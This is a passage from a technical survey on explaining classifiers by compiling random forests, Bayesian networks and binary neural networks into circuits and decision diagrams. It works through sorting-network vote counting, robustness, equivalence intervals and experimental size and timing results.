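Without auxiliary variables, a CNF can become too large. Suppose a forest has 25 trees, each testing a different yes/no feature. A CNF for the majority needs a clause for every set of 13 trees, requiring at least one of them to vote yes, for a total of 5,200,300 clauses. Audemard and colleagues prove that neither CNF nor DNF can represent every forest in polynomial size. A compact class formula has to be a circuit, in which different parts can share subformulas.

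### Counting votes with a sorting network

Choi and colleagues described a forest's class formula as a majority gate whose inputs are the formulas of the trees. In 2026, Ji and Darwiche built this gate from a sorting network, a design that Kenneth Batcher published in 1968 for sorting numbers in hardware.

A sorting network consists of comparators, each of which takes two values and outputs the larger one first. If the values are Boolean and true counts as larger than false, the first output is the OR of the two inputs and the second is their AND. Sorting moves all the trues to the front, so the k-th output of the network is true exactly when at least k of its inputs are true.

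Ji and Darwiche feed formulas into the network instead of truth values. For two classes, the method has four steps:

1. Write the class formula of every tree, using the recursive form described earlier.
2. Add copies of *false* until the number of inputs is a power of two.
3. Replace each comparator with one OR gate and one AND gate.
4. Take the output in position n/2, rounded up, where n is the number of trees.

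For three trees with formulas a, b and c, the inputs are a, b, c and *false*. The network has five comparators.

| Comparator | Inputs | First output (OR) | Second output (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | a ∨ b | ab |
| 2 | c and *false* | c | *false* |
| 3 | a ∨ b and c | a ∨ b ∨ c | (a ∨ b)c |
| 4 | ab and *false* | ab | *false* |
| 5 | (a ∨ b)c and ab | (a ∨ b)c ∨ ab | abc |

The sorted outputs are a ∨ b ∨ c, then (a ∨ b)c ∨ ab, then abc, then *false*. They mean at least one vote, at least two, at least three, and at least four, which is impossible with three trees. The majority is the second output:

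(a ∨ b)c ∨ ab

Substituting the formulas of the lender's trees gives

(A ∨ B)(¬A ∨ C)(A ∨ ¬C) ∨ AB

Multiplying out the brackets gives AC ∨ ¬AB¬C ∨ AB. The consensus of the last two terms is B¬C, which absorbs ¬AB¬C and leaves the familiar prime implicants AB, AC and B¬C. No auxiliary variables remain, so this is a class formula. Feeding the trees' refusal formulas into the same network gives the formula for refusals.

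With eight trees, the fourth output is true when at least four trees vote for the class, so a tied instance satisfies the formulas of both classes.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, counting the votes for one class is not enough. Ji and Darwiche give an example with ten trees and two instances.

| | Votes for c1 | Votes for c2 | Votes for c3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
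| Instance 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | c1 |
| Instance 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | c3 |

Class c1 gets four votes both times but wins only once. The formula therefore has to compare c1 with each rival. With n trees, c1 has at least as many votes as c3 exactly when

(trees that vote for c1) + (trees that do not vote for c3) ≥ n

The sum is 4 + 7 = 11 for the first instance, so c1 passes, and 4 + 5 = 9 for the second, so c1 fails. A sorting network can test this condition. Its 2n inputs are the formulas of the trees for c1 and the negated formulas for c3, and its n-th output is true if at least n inputs are true. Joining the results for all the rivals with AND gives the class formula for c1.

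The size of a class formula is at most proportional to S + nk log² n, where n is the number of trees, k is the number of classes, and S is the total size of the tree formulas. The circuit therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of trees. With two classes and 1,000 trees, the network has 24,063 comparators.

### From a circuit to a tractable decision graph

The circuit is a correct class formula, but it may not be or-decomposable, in which case the linear-time shortcut for finding the complete reason can fail. For example, the two sides of the OR in the majority formula share A and B. For the applicant AB¬C, replacing the false literals turns the formula into AB and loses the other sufficient reason, B¬C.

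Replacing the literals narrows each tree's formula separately, before the network counts the votes. The resulting formula covers only reasons that guarantee the votes of a fixed majority of trees, so for yes/no features its prime implicants are the majority reasons.

Ji and Darwiche solve this problem by running the same network on decision graphs instead of circuits. They turn each tree into a graph whose leaves are *true* and *false*, and each comparator computes the OR and the AND of two graphs. To combine two graphs, the algorithm:

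1. starts at the two roots and creates a node for the feature tested at the first root
2. follows each possible value of that feature and combines the graphs that remain, in the same way
3. keeps track of which values are still possible for each feature, and drops any edge that none of them can follow
4. stops when either graph has shrunk to *true* or *false*, and stores every result for reuse.

Step 3 ensures that the new graph has the weak test-once property, which the linear-time methods for complete and general reasons require.

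For the lender's forest, the resulting graph can test A first. If A is true, approval requires B or C. If A is false, it requires B and ¬C. The closed form for the complete reason then gives B for the branch the applicant AB¬C takes, and (B¬C ∨ A) for the other branch. Joining them with AND gives

B ∧ (B¬C ∨ A) = B(A ∨ ¬C)

This is the correct complete reason, and it contains both AB and B¬C.

However, applying OR and AND to graphs takes much more work than applying them to circuits, where each operation adds a single gate. The resulting graph can be much larger than either input, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on the work required. With more than two classes, they avoid some of this work by leaving the comparisons with different rival classes as separate graphs joined by AND. Complete and general reasons can still be computed from these graphs in linear time, but finding out how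 to reach a particular class requires merging them into one.

### How large the results are

Other researchers had already compiled forests into decision diagrams, mainly to make the forests easier to read. Gossen and Steffen used algebraic decision diagrams, which are ordered diagrams whose leaves can hold values other than true and false. Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen later developed a compiler that was about 13 times faster on average but produced graphs about three times as large. Ji and Darwiche compared their plain circuits with the published results for the algebraic diagrams, using forests with the same number of trees and a maximum depth of four. The table shows 5 of the 19 datasets.

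| Dataset | Trees | Classes | Circuit nodes | Circuit, seconds | Diagram nodes | Diagram, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 100 | 5 | 83,106 | 7.11 | 1,109,022 | 3,297 |
| wine | 25 | 3 | 3,836 | 0.24 | 9,124,186 | 2,544 |
| waveform | 15 | 3 | 2,202 | 0.08 | 33,892,041 | 593 |
| twonorm | 15 | 2 | 835 | 0.01 | 9,286,188 | 2,246 |
| xd6 | 100 | 2 | 4,610 | 0.20 | 46 | 0.22 |

The 7.11 seconds for ecoli was the longest time for any circuit. The timings come from different machines, but hardware differences alone can't explain a gap of several hundredfold. With 1,000 trees, the slowest dataset took 324 seconds and produced about 3.8 million nodes.

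The comparison is less favourable to the circuits than it looks, because we can use the diagrams to answer some questions that we cannot answer efficiently with the circuits. In the last row, the 100 trees for xd6 compute a very simple function. This is visible in the diagram, which has only 46 nodes, but not in the circuit, which still contains every tree.

The tractable graphs are a fairer measure of what explanations cost. The next table gives averages per class.

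| Dataset | Trees | Plain circuit, nodes | Tractable form, nodes | Tractable form, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| iris | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 |
| xd6 | 100 | 2,318 | 43 | 1.7 |

For wine, the tractable form is more than 1,600 times as large as the circuit, but for iris and xd6 it is much smaller. The number of trees predicts difficulty poorly, since the hardest forest in the table has only 25. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets and forests of between 9 and 32 trees for the other seven.

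Once the graphs exist, explanations are usually quick. Ji and Darwiche explained up to 100 decisions per dataset. On most datasets, listing every sufficient reason for a decision took well under a second on average. The main exception was ionosphere, which has 34 features, the most of any dataset. Its decisions had 761 sufficient reasons on average, and listing them took 77 seconds. Listing the 778 necessary reasons took only 3 seconds.

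### Robustness and the shortest ways to flip a decision

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features whose values must change to flip it. This is the length of the shortest necessary reason. Ji and Darwiche compute it from the complete reason without listing the necessary reasons, using these rules:

- The robustness of a literal is 1, because changing one feature makes it false.
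- The robustness of an AND is the smallest robustness among its parts, because making one part false is enough.
- The robustness of an OR is the sum over its parts, because every part has to become false.

The sum is correct only because the parts of each OR share no features. Otherwise, one change might make two parts false, and the sum would count it twice. For the complete reason B(A ∨ ¬C), A ∨ ¬C has robustness 1 + 1 = 2 and B has robustness 1, so the decision has robustness 1, meaning that losing the income is enough for a refusal. The computation takes linear time, and the algorithm can also record which sets of features achieve the minimum.

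If a feature has more than two values, the user also needs to know which new values will change the decision, and general necessary reasons contain this information. To find only the shortest reasons, Ji and Darwiche convert the general reason into clauses and discard any clause with features outside the minimal sets already found. They then apply the resolution rule separately to the clauses for each set. Discarding the longer clauses is safe because resolution on these clauses never removes a feature, so a long clause cannot produce a short one.

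Average robustness ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 features across the 19 datasets, so many decisions can be flipped by changing a single feature. But robustness measures only how many features must change, not how far their values must move, so an instance with low robustness may still be far from a threshold. The change may also be one that no person could make, such as becoming 30 years younger.

### Choosing between a solver and a compiler

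| | Solver | Plain circuit | Tractable graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests in the experiments | 100 trees, up to 8 levels | up to 1,000 trees, 4 levels | 9 to 100 trees, 4 levels |
| One sufficient reason | usually under a second | needs a solver | yes |
| All sufficient reasons | one after another, often too slow | needs a solver | usually under a second after compilation |
| Complete and general reasons | not directly | no linear-time method | linear time |
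| Robustness | a separate search for each decision | needs a solver | linear time |

A solver is the better choice for a large forest when each person needs only one reason for the decision about them. It requires almost no preparation and can also answer other yes/no questions. For example, Izza and colleagues use their encodings to check whether changing a sensitive attribute can affect a forest's decisions.

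When a random forest is small or computes a simple function, compiling it is worthwhile if users want every reason for a decision or the easiest ways to change it. Compiling the wine forest took almost an hour per class. A solver that takes one second per reason could produce about 3,000 reasons in that time. After compilation, listing all the sufficient reasons for a wine decision, about 40 on average, took 1.3 seconds.

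## Compiling Bayesian network and neural network classifiers into decision diagrams

Trees and forests consist of explicit tests, so their class formulas follow from their structure. Bayesian networks and neural networks compute with numbers. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities that describes how it depends on the variables that point to it. As a classifier, the network computes the probability of a class for each instance and outputs yes if that probability reaches a threshold. A neural network consists of neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

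In both cases, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the number falls. If each feature has finitely many values, the decisions therefore have a class formula, but it is difficult to find a compact one without listing every instance.

### Tracking the evidence

In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012, first published in 2003), Chan and Darwiche compile naive Bayes classifiers into ordered decision diagrams. These are decision graphs in which every path tests the features in the same order, although a path may skip some. Their example is the pregnancy classifier from the first section, which uses a urine test (U), a blood test (B) and a scan (S). The probability of pregnancy is 87% before any test, and the classification threshold is 90%.

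The algorithm works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On this scale, the starting value is 1.9 and the threshold is 2.2. Because of the independence assumption in naive Bayes, each result adds a fixed weight to the total. For example, the urine test is positive for 73% of pregnant patients and 10.7% of other patients, so a positive result adds log(0.73/0.107) = 1.9.

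| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Urine (U) | +1.9 | −1.2 |
| Blood (B) | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Scan (S) | +4.5 | −2.3 |

Branching on U and then on B gives four cases.

| Results so far | Total | Probability | Total if S is positive | Total if S is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U positive, B positive | 5.6 | 99.6% | 10.1 (yes) | 3.3 (yes) |
| U positive, B negative | 2.9 | 94.8% | 7.4 (yes) | 0.6 (no) |
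| U negative, B positive | 2.5 | 92.4% | 7.0 (yes) | 0.2 (no) |
| U negative, B negative | −0.2 | 44.9% | 4.3 (yes) | −2.5 (no) |

In the last three rows, the probabilities differ but the decision depends only on the scan. The same is true for any total that is at least −2.3 and less than 4.5, a range that Chan and Darwiche call an equivalence interval. All three branches can therefore share one node that tests S. In the first row, the decision is yes whatever the scan shows.

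After a negative urine test, both results of the blood test lead to the shared node, so that blood test is unnecessary. The finished diagram has three nodes:

- U leads to B if positive and to S if negative.
- B leads to yes if positive and to S if negative.
- S leads to yes if positive and to no if negative.

The class formula is UB ∨ S, and no probabilities remain in it.

The algorithm computes the equivalence intervals from the leaves upwards. When a new branch reaches some depth, the algorithm looks for an existing node at that depth whose interval contains the branch's total. If there is one, the branch joins it and needs no further exploration.

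The interval at the root describes how much the classifier itself could change without altering any decision. The initial probability of pregnancy could be anything from 68.4% up to 97%. Chan and Darwiche also consider a better urine test, which misses 10% of pregnancies instead of 27% and gives a false alarm for 5% of other patients instead of 10.7%. It would not change any decision either.

Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each function of yes/no features has exactly one ordered diagram with a given feature order and no redundant nodes. Two classifiers are therefore equivalent if and only if these diagrams are identical. Counting the instances with the decision yes takes linear time.

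### How large the diagram gets

After k of the n yes/no features, the diagram has at most 2ᵏ branches, and so at most 2ᵏ nodes at that depth. The classifiers that remain there differ only in their starting totals. As the total rises, the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ways of filling in the other features switch from a no to a yes classification one after another, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different classifiers, each needing one node. The first limit is smaller in the top half of the diagram and the second in the bottom half, so the size grows at most in proportion to 2 to the power n/2. With 30 features, the diagram has at most 98,317 nodes, though there are more than a billion instances.

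Shih and colleagues prove that this compilation is NP-hard, so a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. They use the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number a becomes a feature that adds a to the total if it is true and subtracts a if it is false, so an equal split is an instance whose total is zero. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half of the instances have a positive total if no equal split exists, and fewer than half do if one exists. Counting these instances is easy on a diagram, so a fast compiler would solve the splitting problem quickly.

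The order of the features affects the size of the decision diagram. In the pregnancy example, testing S between U and B requires four nodes instead of three. Chan and Darwiche compiled random classifiers with 30 features and averaged 66,160 nodes per diagram with random orders. Sorting the features by how strongly they affect the total reduced this to about 50,100, whether the strongest came first or last. They also compiled classifiers trained on public datasets, trying 100 random orders and the two sorted ones for each.

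| Dataset | Features | Instances | Limit on nodes | Smallest diagram, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 36 | about 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| mushroom | 22 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10⁸ | 43,638 |

The worst variable order gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best. A diagram with 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. The mushroom classifier compiles well because many of its probabilities are 0 or 1, which makes many branches equivalent.

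### Latent trees and minimum-cardinality explanations

Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped Bayesian networks with the class at the root, the features at the leaves and hidden variables in between. For example, several symptoms may share a hidden cause, so they remain related even when the class is known. The algorithm therefore branches on all the features below one hidden variable before it compares branches. Those features then affect the rest of the tree only by changing the starting probability, as in a naive Bayes classifier. The upper limit on the diagram's size is higher, with an exponent of 3n/4 instead of n/2.

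They computed sufficient reasons and minimum-cardinality explanations from the diagrams. A minimum-cardinality explanation identifies which of an instance's positive features are responsible for a positive decision. To find one, they switched as many positive features as possible to negative without changing the decision, and left the negative features as they were. In the university-admissions example, a candidate who meets all four criteria has three sufficient reasons but only one minimum-cardinality explanation, which consists of work experience and good grades.

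In that example, meeting another criterion never hurts a candidate. A classifier with this property is called monotone. Shih and colleagues prove that the minimum-cardinality explanations of a monotone classifier match its shortest sufficient reasons. Minimum-cardinality explanations can be computed in time linear in the size of the diagram, which is not guaranteed for sufficient reasons.

A classifier that uses 16 votes in the US House of Representatives to predict whether a member is a Republican shows how minimum-cardinality explanations differ from sufficient reasons. It is right 91% of the time, and its diagram has 630 nodes. One Republican had voted yes seven times. One minimum-cardinality explanation keeps three of those votes, on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime. The prediction would have been the same if the member had voted no on the other four, but this assumes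 that the member's no votes stay the same. A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction however the votes outside it change, and it can include no votes. The shortest of the 30 sufficient reasons contain nine votes, and in one of these, five are no votes.

To find the sufficient reasons for one decision, the algorithm skips any branch that would add a value the instance does not have. On four datasets with 15 to 22 features, this took about 0.02 seconds per instance. The results were 4 to 15 times smaller than a diagram of all the prime implicants.

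### Bayesian networks of any shape

In 2019, Shih, Choi and Darwiche published a compiler for Bayesian networks of any shape, but it handled only two classes. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* presents a much faster compiler without this restriction. Its main idea is to look for decisions that are already certain when only some features are known.

Suppose the remaining features are connected to the class and the known features only through one hidden yes/no condition. The network gives the following joint probabilities for the known features.

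| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Class 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Further test results can make the condition more or less likely, but class 1 is more probable than class 2 in both columns, so it will remain more probable whatever the results. The algorithm records the decision and skips the remaining features. With more than two classes, it rules a class out as soon as a single other class is at least as probable in every column.

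The algorithm first builds a circuit for the instances outside a class and then negates it. The result is an or-decomposable class formula, so computing the complete reason for a decision takes linear time.

In tests on 554 problems with up to 30 features and a limit of four hours each, the new algorithm solved 492 and the 2019 compiler solved 166. On four problems with 22 features, the older compiler had needed between three and eight hours, while the new one took between 12 seconds and 32 minutes. Its largest circuit for these problems had 2,894 nodes, for more than four million instances. All 554 problems had two classes, because the older compiler cannot handle more, so the tests do not show how the new method scales with the number of classes. The only example with more than two is the disease classifier mentioned earlier, which has three classes and 18 instances.

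### From neurons to circuits

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile networks with yes/no inputs and step activations. Every signal in such a network is 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, as a naive Bayes classifier does, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile it. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

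1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

The neuron's output is true if C is false and at least one of A and B is true, or if A, B and C are all true. Its formula is therefore ¬C(A ∨ B) ∨ ABC.

A single neuron cannot compute the lender's function. Asking for a large loan helps an applicant who has only collateral and hurts one who has only an income, while an input to a neuron always pushes the total in the same direction. Three neurons can do it:

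- Neuron 1 outputs 1 if A + C ≥ 2, so its formula is AC.
- Neuron 2 outputs 1 if B − C ≥ 1, so its formula is B¬C.
- The output neuron adds the outputs of the other two and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1, which makes it an OR.

Connecting the three formulas the way the neurons are connected gives the circuit AC ∨ B¬C. This is a correct class formula, but it is not or-decomposable.

The second stage makes the circuit tractable by replacing each gate with a diagram, starting from the inputs. If C comes first in the order, the diagram for AC tests C and then A, and the diagram for B¬C tests C and then B. The diagram for their OR tests C, then A if the loan is large or B if it is small, which is the lender's original tree. Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on whole formulas instead of single features and are sometimes exponentially smaller than ordered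 diagrams. Combining two diagrams takes polynomial time, but a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

Neurons with many inputs are a problem even before the second stage, since the upper bound for a neuron with 256 inputs is on the order of 2¹²⁸ nodes. The bound is far lower if all the weights are integers. Fixing some inputs only changes the threshold that the others have to reach, and integer weights allow few different thresholds. The number of nodes is then at most proportional to nW, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the threshold and all the weights.

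Rounding any weights and multiplying them by a constant turns them into whole numbers. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With one digit of precision, the neurons were right about 97.8% of the time, and with two digits, 98.6%. With five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory. The guarantees hold for the rounded neuron, which may disagree with the original on some inputs.

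### Two networks for handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues also compiled small convolutional networks that classify black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a patch of nine pixels. The researchers trained the networks with smooth activation functions and then replaced these with step functions.

A neural network that separated zeros from ones with 98.7% accuracy became a decision diagram of 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, the shortest sufficient reason consists of three white pixels. The network classifies any image with these three pixels as a zero, even one whose other 253 pixels the researchers filled in to look like a one. The explanation is correct, but it shows that the network learned to separate the training images by certain pixels without learning what a zero looks like.

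They then trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights to separate ones from twos. The networks had similar accuracy but differed in robustness, measured in pixels.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| Diagram, nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Robustness, average over all possible images | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Robustness, maximum | 27 | 13 |
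| Robustness, average over test images | 4.5 | 2.6 |

To compute the average over all 2²⁵⁶ images, the algorithm first finds the images that keep their class after any single change. It then finds the images that stay within this set after any single change, repeats this step on each new set, and counts the images in each. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are random patterns, so the last row is a better guide to the networks' robustness on real digits. The gap is narrower in that row, but the first network is still more robust.

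These results date from 2020, and the networks were tiny. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses binary decision diagrams to answer quantitative questions about similar networks. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) proposes another way to build the diagram for a single neuron and applies it to verifying neural networks.

### Explaining a linear classifier directly

Huang and colleagues object that someone who wants only a few explanations doesn't need a canonical diagram, and that compiling one is less likely to scale than explaining the classifier directly. As evidence, they cite *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020). A linear classifier adds up one number for each feature value and compares the total with a threshold. Two-class naive Bayes classifiers and single neurons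 are both linear classifiers.

In the pregnancy classifier, for example, the total is 10.1 if all three tests are positive, which is 7.9 above the threshold. The direct method first calculates how much the total would drop if each result were negative instead: 3.1 for the urine test, 2.7 for the blood test and 6.8 for the scan. A set of results is enough for the decision if the drops for all the other results add up to no more than 7.9.

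The shortest sufficient reason keeps the results with the largest possible losses. Keeping only the scan leaves possible losses of 3.1 + 2.7 = 5.8, so a positive scan is enough. If the scan can change, the possible loss is 6.8, and neither of the other results can change as well. The second sufficient reason is therefore a positive urine test and a positive blood test. The two reasons are the prime implicants of UB ∨ S, and the method found them without a diagram.

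The running time for n features grows only as n log n, and most of it goes to sorting the features by possible loss. The method can also list every sufficient reason. It goes through the features from largest loss to smallest, decides whether to keep or drop each one, and abandons a choice as soon as the remaining features could no longer guarantee the decision. Every choice it pursues therefore leads to a sufficient reason, and the time between one reason and the next is at most proportional to the number of features. No comparably fast method is known for decision trees.

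Numeric features do not have to be divided into intervals. If a higher income raises the total, the worst case is the lowest possible income, and the reason contains a condition such as "income at least 40,000".

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets and listed up to a million sufficient reasons per decision directly from each classifier, without compiling it. The listing never took more than 12 seconds, and a single reason took a few tens of microseconds. Anchors took 1.55 seconds on average to produce an explanation without a guarantee. The existing compiler, limited to two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, succeeded for only 9 of the 37 classifiers. For those nine, even ignoring compilation time, listing the reasons from the diagram was 4 to 20 times slower than the direct method.

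The 28 failures make compilation look harder than it is. The compiler accepted only yes/no features, so the researchers had to replace each category with one-hot variables and retrain the classifiers on many more features. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm branches on categories directly, and it compiled the mushroom classifier, which has 10¹⁴ instances, into a diagram with fewer than 44,000 nodes. The comparison of listing times does not depend on the failures, however, and it undermines the argument that compiling a classifier once is worthwhile because the result can be used for many decisions. For linear classifiers, compiling is not worthwhile if only sufficient reasons are needed.

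### Questions about every instance

Darwiche and Hirth defend compilation on the broader grounds that a classifier's symbolic form can be used to explain its decisions, measure their robustness, detect bias and prove properties such as monotonicity. A lender, for example, may want a guarantee that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

For a linear classifier, some of these questions are easy to answer without a diagram. The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features whose possible losses together push the total below the threshold. For the patient with three positive tests, the robustness is two, since 6.8 + 3.1 exceeds 7.9. A decision is biased if the possible losses from the protected features alone are enough to flip it. The weights also show which way each feature pushes the decision.

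Questions about all instances are harder. Counting how many applicants a linear classifier would approve is as hard as splitting numbers into groups with equal sums. Determining whether a protected feature ever affects a decision is also hard. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold, and Shi and colleagues point out that checking whether such a combination exists is NP-hard even for a single neuron. Both questions can be answered in linear time on a compiled diagram. Checking whether a classifier is monotone takes time quadratic in the size of an ordered diagram.

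For networks with several layers, the method of adding up losses does not work, because a change in one input can push the output in either direction. The alternative to compilation is then a solver, which can find a sufficient reason for one decision or measure its robustness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that solvers scale to larger networks than compilers do. But computing a network's average robustness requires counting, which is believed to be harder than the yes/no questions that a SAT solver answers. Comparing the two digit networks over all possible images therefore required a compiled form or some other way to count. Shi and colleagues consider approximate counting a promising compromise for networks too large to compile.
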